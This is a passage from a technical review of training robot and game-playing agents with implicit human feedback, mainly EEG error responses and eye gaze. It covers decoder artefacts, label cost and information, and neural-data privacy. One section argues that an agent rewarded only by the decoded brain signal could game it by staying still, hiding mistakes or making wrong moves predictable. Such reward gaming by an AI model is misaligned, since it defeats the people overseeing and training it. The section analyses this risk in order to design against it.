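In Iturrate and colleagues' reaching experiments, decoder accuracy stayed level while the devices improved, which is some reassurance about changing error rates. For most people, calibration also included at least one run in which the device was already learning, so the decoder's examples didn't all come from sessions with 20% errors. But overall accuracy can stay level even if the decoder gets worse at detecting mistakes. Suppose it detects 70% of mistakes and recognises 78% of correct moves. If half of the moves are mistakes, it is right 74% of the time. If only 10% are mistakes and it still recognises 78%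 of correct moves, it could detect just 38% of mistakes and still be right 74% of the time. Reporting the two rates separately for early and late learning would show whether this had happened.

### Artefacts

A decoder can also classify moves as correct or wrong without using the brain's response to a mistake. The front of the eye is positively charged relative to the back, so eye movements change the voltage at nearby electrodes. If wrong moves usually go left and correct moves usually go right, a decoder can learn to distinguish them by the person's eye movements. Tensed muscles also add electrical activity.

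As precautions, Iturrate and colleagues asked people to save blinks and eye movements for rest periods, and included every direction of movement among both the correct and the wrong examples. They then tested whether the decoder's features could distinguish directions when the judgement stayed the same, for example left from right among correct moves only. Accuracy averaged 52% for the cursor, 50% for the simulated arm and 49% for the real one, all below the thresholds of 54% to 56% for a better-than-chance result.

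This is good evidence that the decoder didn't rely on direction. It doesn't exclude every kind of eye movement, because a person might blink or look back at the target after any wrong move. Researchers can check for this by recording the eyes separately and training a decoder on those recordings alone. If this decoder does as well as the EEG decoder, the brain signal may be unnecessary. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that eye movements had little influence on the signals used for decoding in the studies they reviewed, but they still recommend checking each time.

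People's own movements can be a bigger problem. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), 12 people watched an agent move through a maze. An arrow showed the right direction at each junction, and people pressed a button if the agent went the wrong way. When they pressed, the decoder received the EEG from 0.2 seconds before the press to 0.4 seconds after it. When they didn't, it received the same length of EEG around the moment the agent reached the junction. Every "error" example therefore contained a finger movement and no "correct" example did, so the decoder could have scored well just by detecting the movement.

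In some conditions, a tone or vibration also accompanied the agent's arrival at the junction. It was either helpful (a positive tone for a correct move) or misleading (a negative tone for a correct move). The final version of the decoder was right 82% of the time without these signals, 88% with a helpful tone and 82% with a misleading one. With vibration, it was right 90% of the time when the signal was helpful and 86% when it was misleading. Misleading signals may have made people's responses less clear, but they could also have affected when people pressed the button. The alignment creates another shortcut, because only the examples without a press were centred on the tone or vibration.

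The button was useful because it recorded what the person thought had happened and roughly when they noticed, which the experimenter's labels don't. Researchers could keep this advantage by asking for the answer a second or two later, or by having people press the button for correct moves in half of the sessions. Batzianoulis and colleagues' control, in which somebody else held the joystick, served a similar purpose.

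A decoder can also pick up the watcher's response to what appears on the screen rather than their judgement of the agent. In the maze game that Xu and colleagues used, the agent blinked briefly when it hit a wall. Only mistakes could cause this blink, so a response to it would help a decoder identify mistakes even if the watcher made no judgement. The lights in Lingelbach and colleagues' surgical task created a similar problem. Giving correct and wrong actions the same visual effects avoids both problems.

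An engineer might accept an artefact that works as feedback. If a person always winces when the arm hits the bottle, the wince is useful implicit feedback, and a camera might detect it more cheaply. But a decoder that depends on movement won't work for someone who can't move, and one that depends on the target's direction may fail when the target is elsewhere.

### Serious and trivial mistakes

The brain's response varies from one mistake to another, and a label of "error" or "no error" doesn't capture that variation. In *Wronger than wrong* (2017), people watched a virtual arm miss a glass by a little or a lot. The early negative response and the theta rhythm were stronger for large misses than for small ones, but the later positive wave did not show this difference. An agent could in principle use these differences to learn which mistakes are worse.

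Xu and colleagues also argue that error detection is a matter of degree. They found a 5-point gap in detection rates between moves to a wrong square and mistakes that left the agent where it was, but the gap could be chance. They compared 37 mistakes of the first kind with 34 of the second, and the detection rates of individual mistakes had a standard deviation of about 13 points, so the gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

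The wider spread of accuracy across wrong moves is better evidence. Within each person, the standard deviation was 0.28, against 0.14 for correct moves. Some of that difference would arise by chance if each person saw most of the wrong moves only a few times. But if the spread across wrong moves were entirely chance, averaging over 12 people would reduce it to about

$$\frac{0.28}{\sqrt{12}}\approx 0.08$$

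and it actually fell to 0.13. This assumes that everyone saw the same moves. If some people missed some of them, chance would account for more of the remaining spread.

Even if a watcher's response grows with the size of a mistake, it may not reflect how much the mistake matters. A robot arm that swings far out through empty air makes a large but harmless error, while a gripper that closes slightly too loosely makes a small error but may drop a can ten seconds later. If the watcher responds more strongly to errors that are easier to see, the agent will receive a larger penalty for the swing than for the loose grip. The task's own reward can correct this because it takes the dropped can into account.

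The decoder's error probability estimates how likely it is that an error occurred, not how severe the error was. A collision during a noisy stretch of EEG can therefore get a lower probability than a slight detour during a clean one. To use the output as a graded reward, researchers would have to train the decoder on mistakes of known severity and check that its output rises with severity.

### Looking without attending

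Gaze has the same ambiguity. A person can look at the cereal box while thinking about lunch, or look at the can while monitoring the bottle next to it. An eye tracker can't detect the second case, which is called covert attention.

Brain recordings can sometimes show where a person is directing their attention even when their eyes don't move. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe a study by Llera and colleagues in which eight people attended to the left or right without moving their eyes while the researchers recorded the magnetic fields of their brains. Alpha rhythms (about 8 to 12 hertz) at the back of the head differed between the two sides, and a classifier used this difference to infer the direction of attention. Finding which of five objects on a cluttered table someone is monitoring would be much harder than telling left from right.

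In *Cognitive Reinforcement*, Armengol-Urpi, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues (2026) combined EEG with eye tracking to measure both gaze and covert attention. They trained novices to classify images without telling them that one region mattered more than the rest. As people learned, their gaze and covert attention both shifted towards that region, though they couldn't say what guided their decisions. Some trained people then received feedback based on their own gaze and improved more than an equally trained group that didn't receive it.

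Asking these people which part of the image mattered would not have revealed what they had learned, which is an argument for using implicit signals. The feedback also shows that their gaze contained information useful for the task. But gaze and covert attention agreed here, so the result provides little guidance for cases where they differ. The images were also still, whereas when people watch a moving robot, their eyes may follow whatever moves.

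Gaze can also correctly show what a person is attending to but relate to a different action from the one under way. For example, a demonstrator may look from the can to the marked spot half a second before the gripper has fully closed. A record that pairs each image with the current gaze will then associate closing the gripper with the marked spot. The wider time window that Banayeeanzade and colleagues use for gaze maps helps because it includes the earlier look at the can, but it doesn't distinguish idle looks from purposeful ones. To do that, a researcher could hide or move the object after the look and see whether the person's next action changes.

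### Differences between people and days

Decoder accuracy varied widely among the 12 people in Xu and colleagues' experiment. The decoder detected 60% of mistakes and recognised 56% of correct moves for the person with the weakest results, compared with 80% and 85% for the person with the strongest. If moves decoded as correct earned a reward of 1 and those decoded as mistakes earned 0, the average rewards for right and wrong moves would differ by 0.16 for the first person and 0.65 for the second. Assuming independent errors, an agent would need nearly 30 times as many labels from the first person to tell right moves from wrong ones with the same confidence. Akinola and colleagues also found that signals from two of seven people didn't help the robot.

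Some researchers call people who can't operate a brain-computer interface "BCI illiterate". Critics object to the term because the system may be at fault rather than the user. The term also comes mainly from work on active interfaces, which take practice, whereas an error response needs none.

Iturrate and colleagues' results support the critics. Only one person's decoder failed with the simulated arm, and the same person's decoders beat chance with the cursor and the real arm, in sessions about two and a half weeks apart. So that person could produce a usable signal. A poorly fitting cap, a bad calibration session, boredom or ordinary day-to-day variation could explain the failure. Before an agent starts to learn from someone, a short test on known mistakes would show whether the decoder works that day.

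The response can be quite stable. Chavarriaga and colleagues reported that decoders in two studies performed as well several months after calibration as they had at first. But most of the evidence comes from young adults. The average age was 23 in Albrecht and Bellebaum's study and 25 in Pezzetta's. The response to one's own errors changes with age, and Chavarriaga and colleagues noted that how this affects decoding had not yet been assessed.

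In the follow-up to the can study, Kim and colleagues found that agents learned faster with the EEG reward for nearly all of the 12 people, including those whose decoders were only moderately accurate. They take this as evidence that the method tolerates differences between people. The evidence would be stronger if the benefit had clearly grown with decoder accuracy. The benefit would also hardly depend on accuracy if the extra reward helped for reasons unrelated to the EEG, which is a real possibility with replayed recordings.

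### Whose judgement it is

Even a perfect decoder of error responses only shows what the watcher believes. Suppose a robot arm is meant to pick up a can, but the watcher thinks it should pick up a lemon. The watcher may produce a clear error response each time the arm moves towards the can, and a good decoder will report it reliably. An agent trained on these responses would learn the wrong task, and it would learn that task faster with better electrodes.

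Labels from several people help only if those people misunderstand the scene in different ways. They might all make the same mistake if, for example, the camera angle makes the gripper look closer to the bottle than it is. A more direct check is to ask people now and then what they think the robot should do. Pezzetta did something similar, asking participants after 10% of the movements whether the arm had taken the glass.

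A related problem arises when the person disagrees with some of the experimenter's calibration labels, because their real judgement then becomes noise in the decoder's training data. This matters most for preferences, where the only correct answer is the person's own. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues mention an experiment by Iwane and colleagues on error responses in people who judged a robot arm only by their own criteria.

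In the shell game, a player who points to the correct shell without knowing that the ball has been switched has made a mistake from their own point of view. Albrecht and Bellebaum think surprise explains observers' brain responses better than a reaction to that mistake does. But if observers sometimes take the point of view of whoever they're watching, someone who knows that the can is outside the robot camera's view might respond differently to the same movement than someone who doesn't.

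The response also depends on what the watcher has at stake. In *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents* (Musco, Sacheli and colleagues, 2025), 24 people in a brain scanner took turns playing notes with a partner who was wrong half the time. They believed the partner was a person in some sessions and a computer in others, and they lost points for the partner's mistakes in some sessions but not in others. Software could identify from brain activity after a mistake whether the partner was supposedly human or a computer, but only when the two shared a goal. A decoder calibrated on people with nothing at stake may therefore be trained on a somewhat different response from the one people have when a robot's mistakes affect them.

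### What an agent could learn from the signal itself

In Kim's design, the brain reward is $1-p_t$, so it is highest when the decoder finds no sign of an error. An agent trained only on this reward would learn to avoid triggering the watcher's error response, and moving correctly is only one way to do that. It could also stay still, make mistakes where the watcher can't see them, or drift off course too slowly for any one moment to stand out. This is an argument from the form of the reward, not an experimental result.

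An agent could also learn to be predictable. Suppose the arm makes a movement $x_t$, the watcher expects $\hat x_t$, and the expectation adjusts by a fraction $\eta$ of the difference each time:

$$\hat x_{t+1}=\hat x_t+\eta\,(x_t-\hat x_t)$$

If $\eta$ is 0.2 and the arm keeps making the same wrong movement, only about 11% of the original surprise remains after ten repetitions. A decoder that responds only to surprise will by then give the agent nearly the full reward for the wrong movement. Switching to the correct movement would surprise the watcher and lower the reward.

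The response probably reflects both error and surprise. Let the average penalty be $a$ for a mistake plus $b$ for a complete surprise. A mistake the watcher expects then receives a penalty of $a$, and an unexpected correct movement receives a penalty of $b$. If $b$ is greater than $a$, an agent that learns from immediate rewards will tend to keep making the mistake. Pezzetta's results suggest that $a$ isn't zero, since people still responded to misses when most attempts missed. Testing a decoder on the four kinds of movement in the table would show whether $a$ or $b$ is larger.

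The reaching and can experiments gave agents little chance to learn such tricks. Iturrate's devices had to move at every step, so they couldn't earn rewards by staying still. In Kim's experiments, nobody watched the arm live, so it couldn't change anyone's expectations. An agent that trained for hours with a live watcher would have more opportunity to learn them.

Designs that also use the task's own reward are safer. Xu and colleagues' method reduces the weight of the brain signal during training, and Akinola and colleagues' method uses the signal only to guide exploration. In both, the agent has little reason to keep a useless habit just because it no longer surprises anyone. If the brain signal is the only reward, researchers could show new viewers recordings from early and late in training, in random order, and ask them to rate the agent's behaviour. If the decoder detects fewer errors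 over time but the ratings don't improve, the agent has probably learned to be unsurprising.

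## What implicit feedback costs compared with asking people

Showing people recordings and asking for ratings takes time, but so does fitting an electrode cap and calibrating a decoder. Implicit feedback is worth collecting if an agent learns more from it than from the same person spending the same time on key presses, comparisons or demonstrations, but few studies test this.

### What "faster" counts

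Faster learning can mean that an agent needs fewer attempts, fewer labels or less of a person's time. Most papers report attempts or training steps, and compare their agent with one that has no human help.

| Study | What "faster" counts | Compared with | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akinola and colleagues | Training steps | Agents with a sparse or a hand-made rich reward | 55 minutes per person |
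| Xu and colleagues | Games played and number of labels | A sparse reward, and brain labels at every step | About 13 minutes of watching, plus calibration |
| Kim and colleagues, follow-up to the can study | Return during training | A sparse reward | No live watching, because the software replayed recordings |
| Pani and Yang | Training steps (gains of 6–8% after 20,000) | The same model without gaze | None, because a model predicted the gaze |

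Needing fewer attempts is valuable with a real robot arm, because the arm wears out and somebody has to put the object back after every failure. But most of these agents trained in simulation, where another thousand attempts take only computing time, which usually costs far less per hour than a person's time.

An agent with human help has more information than one without, so it should learn faster. Comparing the two can show at most that the brain signal or gaze contains useful information. It can't show whether recording it was a good use of the person's time.

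### The price of a thousand brain labels

In Akinola and colleagues' experiment, each person spent 5 minutes on practice, 20 on calibration, 5 on testing the decoder and 25 on watching the robot learn. That makes 55 minutes for about 1,000 labels, or 3.3 seconds per label, although the robot moved every 1.5 seconds. The labels from two of the seven people didn't help the robot, so each useful policy took 77 minutes of human time on average. Fitting a cap with 64 electrodes adds to that time. A second task would take less time if the same decoder worked for it, because the person could skip the calibration.

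Calibration can also require explicit labels. A route-planning program supplied the correct answers here, and Akinola and colleagues suggest that a human expert could supply them for tasks that are hard to script. The expert would then have to judge about 600 movements by hand to get a decoder whose labels are much less reliable than the expert's. This makes sense only if the decoder then works for many other tasks, or if the calibration task is much easier to judge than the real one.

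The labels also differ in quality. Suppose right and wrong moves are equally common, and each label is correct with probability $p$, whichever kind of move it describes. If the errors are independent, the information in one label, in bits, is

$$I(p)=1-H(p),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A perfect label contains one bit of information and a random one contains none. $H(p)$ is the uncertainty that remains after the label arrives. The table compares a key press that is right 95% of the time with brain labels at two realistic accuracies. The last column assumes one label every 1.5 seconds and leaves out calibration.

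| Accuracy | Bits per label | Labels worth one key press | Time to match 100 key presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (key press) | 0.71 | 1 | 2.5 minutes |
| 74% | 0.17 | 4 | 10 minutes |
| 60% | 0.03 | 25 | 61 minutes |

At 60% accuracy, Akinola and colleagues' 1,000 labels contain about 29 bits of information, the same as 41 reliable key presses. At 67%, the highest accuracy among the people whose labels helped, they contain as much information as about 120 presses. A person pressing a key every 3 seconds, a comfortable pace, could supply that much information in 2 to 6 minutes.

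This calculation is only a rough guide. Real decoders don't detect mistakes and correct moves equally well, and some of their errors recur for the same kind of mistake, so extra labels may add less than the formula implies. When only a tenth of the moves are wrong, each label contains less information, and a key press is worth about 5 or 28 brain labels instead of 4 or 25. However, 1,000 noisy labels cover more positions than 41 good ones, which may help a network that generalises from one position to another. A brain label must still take far less time and effort to collect than a reliable key press to compete with it.

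### Are key presses reliable?

Xu and colleagues argue that they aren't, at least when an agent moves quickly. They asked online workers to watch an agent in a maze and press one key after each correct move and another after each mistake. The agent was right 80% of the time and moved every 1.5, 1.0 or 0.5 seconds. They collected 281 responses across the three speeds, then removed people who had labelled fewer than half of the moves, which excluded 25% at the slowest speed and 43% at the fastest. The table shows the results for the rest, including comfort ratings from a questionnaire with a scale of 1 to 7.

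| Time between moves | Correct moves labelled correctly | Mistakes labelled correctly | Average delay of the key press | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 74% | 53% | 0.36 s for correct moves, 0.54 s for mistakes | 5.4 |
| 1.0 s | 70% | 53% | 0.29 s and 0.45 s | 4.9 |
| 0.5 s | 56% | 22% | 0.18 s and 0.20 s | 3.9 |

For comparison, the EEG decoder in the same paper detected 73% of mistakes and recognised 70% of correct moves, averaged over 12 people. Xu and colleagues conclude that brain labels are better than manual ones in accuracy, delay and comfort.

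The accuracy figures almost certainly count a missing key press as a wrong answer. Before the researchers excluded any participants, people watching the fastest agent correctly labelled 35% of its correct moves and 14% of its mistakes. Pressing one of the two keys at random after every move would score 50% on average, so most of the failures were probably moves without a timely press. The difference matters for training because a learning algorithm can ignore an unlabelled move, but a wrong label misleads it. A person who answers 78% of the time and is right 95% of the time when they do would also score 74%. The published figures don't separate missing presses from wrong ones, so they can't show how reliable the presses were.

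At the fastest speed, the scoring may also have assigned key presses to the wrong moves. When people had plenty of time, they took 0.54 seconds on average to respond to a mistake. With only half a second between moves, such a response would arrive just after the next move had begun. Delays of about 0.2 seconds seem too short for a considered choice between two keys, which suggests that some presses were late answers to the previous move. Software could partly correct this by shifting each press back in time.

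The key presses came from anonymous online workers, while the brain data came from different people in a laboratory, where it is harder to stop paying attention. The brain recordings used only the slowest speed, so the study doesn't show that EEG works better than key presses with fast agents. The decoder needs 0.8 seconds of EEG after each move, which is longer than the average key press took at any speed. The paper reports comfort ratings only for the key-press group, so it doesn't show whether pressing keys is more comfortable than wearing an electrode cap.

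The experiment shows that constant labelling is unpleasant and that people do it badly when rushed. Even at the slowest speed, only 40% of participants thought they had been able to mark every move correctly, and most wanted 1.5 to 3 seconds or more per move. A simpler design would ask people to press a button only after a mistake. If 20% of moves were mistakes and a move came every 1.5 seconds, they would press once every 7.5 seconds on average.

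### Brain labels against a keyboard

Vukelić and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback in a second experiment with their simulated robot arm. Three people gave feedback through a dry-electrode EEG cap and three others pressed "y" or "n". Each person supplied 1,000 labels. The labels guided the robot's early exploration, as in Akinola and colleagues' method.

The researchers also trained a second policy for each keyboard user, for which the software reversed 30% of the answers. They trained ten robots for 8,000 attempts with each policy. The table shows the average scores, which combine success with how short the path was (1 is perfect).

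| Feedback | First person | Second person | Third person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key presses | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Key presses, 30% reversed | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| EEG (different people) | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Robots without human feedback scored 0.23. Vukelić and colleagues describe EEG as comparable to explicit feedback, which is true of two of the three people. But three people per group are too few to establish whether the two differ in performance. The ten robots per policy don't help, because they show only how much training results vary when the human feedback stays the same.

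Reversing 30% of the key presses reduces the information in a label from 1 bit to 0.12 bits, yet for two of the three people the robots did slightly better afterwards. A thousand labels were evidently more than this method needed, so the experiment could hardly detect a difference in label quality. Giving the robot 50, 100 or 200 labels of each kind would better show how many brain labels it takes to replace a key press.

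The EEG results are also puzzling because the best score, 0.60, came from a decoder with a test AUC of 0.53, which is close to guessing, while the worst came from a decoder with an AUC of 0.65. Each test used only about 60 movements, so an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.07, and the first decoder may have been more accurate than its AUC suggests. The robot may also have benefited from following any consistent policy early on, whatever the labels were. Training a policy on random labels would test that.

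As in the first experiment, a green arrow showed the correct direction before each movement, so the computer already had the answers it was collecting from people's brain signals or key presses. This setup works for comparing two ways of transmitting a judgement, but it doesn't test whether people can judge the robot's movements for themselves. The comparison also gives both methods the same number of labels and leaves out the 400 movements that each EEG user watched for calibration. A keyboard user could have given 400 more labels in that time.

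The haptics experiment described earlier compared EEG with a slider, and neither kind of feedback clearly worked. No study has yet compared what an agent learns from brain signals with what it learns from explicit feedback when both take the same amount of human time.

### Gaze or more demonstrations

Recording gaze is easier to justify, because operators like those in Chuang and colleagues' system already wear a headset that can do it. If eye tracking makes a session 5% longer, the gaze data only has to be more useful than the 5% more demonstrations that could be collected in the same time.

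The equipment can cost more than the time. *GazeAct* used a laboratory eye tracker that records 300 times a second, calibrated it for each participant and each day's shift, and synchronised it with the robot through hardware triggers. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that gaze can be noisy or hard to collect when people give demonstrations in open environments. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* reports that the usefulness of gaze also depends critically on the device people use to give demonstrations.

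The demonstrations in *GazeAct* last about 30 seconds each and add up to 100 hours of robot operation. The robots trained with and without gaze learned from the same demonstrations, so the gain of 10.5 percentage points doesn't show how many extra demonstrations would have the same effect. The researchers have 300 demonstrations per task, so they could estimate this from the existing data by training robots on 75, 150 and 300 demonstrations, with and without gaze. If 150 with gaze did as well as 300 without, gaze would save about 75 minutes of demonstrations per task.

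People can also add gaze to recordings that already exist. For the simulated LIBERO-Spatial tasks, participants watched demonstrations on a screen while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The robot's success rate rose from 57.9% to 69.6%. Adding gaze this way takes viewers' time but no robot time, so it suits a laboratory with many recordings and only one robot.

The Atari scores that Saran and colleagues published are the closest thing to a test of gaze against more demonstrations. The paper reports results for 15 and 300 minutes of play, so we can compare agents trained on 15 minutes with gaze to agents trained on 300 minutes without it. The agents with gaze scored higher in 13 of 20 games. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, they scored 1,200 and the others scored 490.

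But 8 of those 13 wins came in the games where plain behaviour cloning did worse with more data, so a shortage of data wasn't the main problem there. In the 12 games where more data did help, gaze won 5 and lost 7, sometimes by a wide margin. In Enduro, the agents scored 4 with gaze and 386 with more demonstrations, and in Road Runner they scored 12,723 and 29,433. Even 5 wins out of 12 would be a good result for so little recording, but it probably wouldn't hold up, because the later comparison by Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that the same gaze loss improved scores by only about 1%.

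### Labels from AI models

By 2026, researchers could also get rewards, preferences and attention maps from AI models, without any person watching. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes one such system. The agent first explores on its own and collects images. A vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together, then receives pairs of these images with a written description of the goal, such as opening a drawer, and chooses the better one. A preference model learns from these choices, and its score for a state, $\Phi(s)$, provides an extra reward. In potential-based shaping, the standard form is

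$$r'=r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The agent gains reward for moving to a state with a higher score and loses it again for moving back. If the score is fixed, these extra rewards cancel over a whole attempt, except for the scores at the start and end. If the end score is also zero, they don't change which policy is best. A mistaken model can then slow the agent down but not permanently teach it the wrong task, which is a useful safeguard for brain labels too.

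Katkuri (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, has the model rank several images at once instead of comparing two. The Plackett-Luce formula gives the probability of a ranking from best to worst, where $r_i$ is the reward model's score for the image in place $i$:

$$P(1\succ 2\succ\dots\succ K)=\prod_{i=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{r_j}}$$

With two images, this is the usual formula for pairs. A reliable ranking of four images can contain up to $\log_2 24$, or 4.6 bits, as much information as about 160 brain labels that are each right 60% of the time. People can rank images too, so ranking also makes explicit human feedback more efficient.

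AI models also make mistakes. In the more visually complicated Franka Kitchen tasks, the reward-shaping system needed an additional task description to label images more accurately. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) therefore uses a model to label most of the comparisons and a more reliable source, which could be a person, to label a selected few. The model measures how well an image matches a written description, and the system uses the more reliable labels to improve it. This leaves people with a few difficult questions, for which a deliberate answer is much more useful than a noisy brain label.

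Attention maps have a similar rival. Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, replaced a demonstrator's gaze with a map that software makes from the demonstration itself. A vision-language model looks at 25 frames, describes the task and lists the objects that might matter. An object detector tracks them through the video. The model then chooses the objects that explain the demonstrator's action at that point. A pedestrian on the road counts, for instance, while one on the pavement doesn't. The training loss penalises the network for responding to anything outside the resulting map $g_t$:

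$$L=L_{BC}+\lambda\left\lVert(1-g_t)\odot\psi^2(o_t)\right\rVert_2$$

where $\psi(o_t)$ is the network's internal response to the image $o_t$.

This approach improved on behaviour cloning by 104% in simulated driving and by 50% on a real robot arm. Gong and colleagues report that it also beat methods that had access to human gaze. Each driving result rests on only 20 test drives per set of routes. The methods also use different losses as well as different maps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of gaze. Several of the researchers had also worked on the GABRIL study, which supplied the driving demonstrations, and they developed this approach even though they had human gaze data for the task.

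A model may detect that a gripper has hit a bottle, but it can't easily infer that a particular user likes 15 centimetres of clearance or meant the bowl rather than the plate. Human feedback, implicit or explicit, should therefore stay useful longest where people want different things.

### When asking isn't an option

The case for brain signals is strongest for people who can't press buttons, speak or gesture, because they can't replace a label that is right 60% of the time with a reliable key press. Akinola and colleagues mention robots that learn new skills from people with disabilities as a possible use, though they didn't test it. But people who can still control their eyes could look at "right" or "wrong" on a screen, which would be explicit feedback and probably more accurate than a decoded error response.

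Another reason to use implicit feedback is that people's hands may be busy. A driver who has to brake suddenly can't also rate the situation, and a surgeon can't put down an instrument to press a key. Kim and colleagues argue in the can study that error responses provide feedback without interrupting the task. Speed alone is a weaker reason. A brain response comes sooner than a key press and at a more predictable time, which helps identify the event that caused it, but only if events are far enough apart that their responses don't overlap.

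Implicit feedback also becomes less expensive when people would be watching or wearing the equipment anyway. If a safety operator already supervises a robot for eight hours a day, the watching takes no extra time. At one isolated robot movement every 3 seconds, a shift would produce 9,600 brain labels. At 60% accuracy, they would contain as much information as about 390 key presses, without anyone having to remember to press a key. The operator would need to stay attentive and tolerate the cap, and the decoder would have to keep working all day. Headsets already make this arrangement practical for gaze.

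### Consent to an involuntary signal

Kim and colleagues count it as an advantage that error responses are automatic and involuntary, but this also makes consent difficult. A person who presses a key knows what they are disclosing and can decide not to press it, whereas someone wearing an EEG cap can't decide which reactions to have and can be sure of withholding one only by taking off the cap.

The recording can also reveal much more than the agent needs. Akinola and colleagues recorded 64 electrodes 2,048 times a second, so each 0.8-second window contained about 100,000 numbers, from which the decoder extracted a label carrying a few hundredths of a bit of information. The rest may contain signs of drowsiness, boredom or stress. Later software might find things in a stored recording that neither the person nor the researcher anticipated when the person consented. A system can reduce this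 risk by decoding the signal on the device, passing on only the label and deleting the recording. But decoders for new people need large shared data sets, which require keeping recordings.

In 2024, Colorado and California partly addressed this problem by adding neural data to the sensitive information their privacy laws protect. California's definition covers measurements of activity in the central or peripheral nervous system, but not information inferred from non-neural data. That clearly includes EEG but probably not gaze recorded by a camera, even though gaze can also reveal what someone wants. Colorado's amendment applies only to neural data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify people. A company can decode error signals without identifying anyone, so the amendment may not cover that use.

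The European Union's AI Act, also passed in 2024, instead restricts what software may infer. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A robot that learned from a factory worker's stress could fall under this ban. It is less clear whether the ban covers a decoder that reports only "error" or "no error", because noticing a mistake isn't obviously an emotion. The employer might still learn from the same signal how closely the worker was paying attention.
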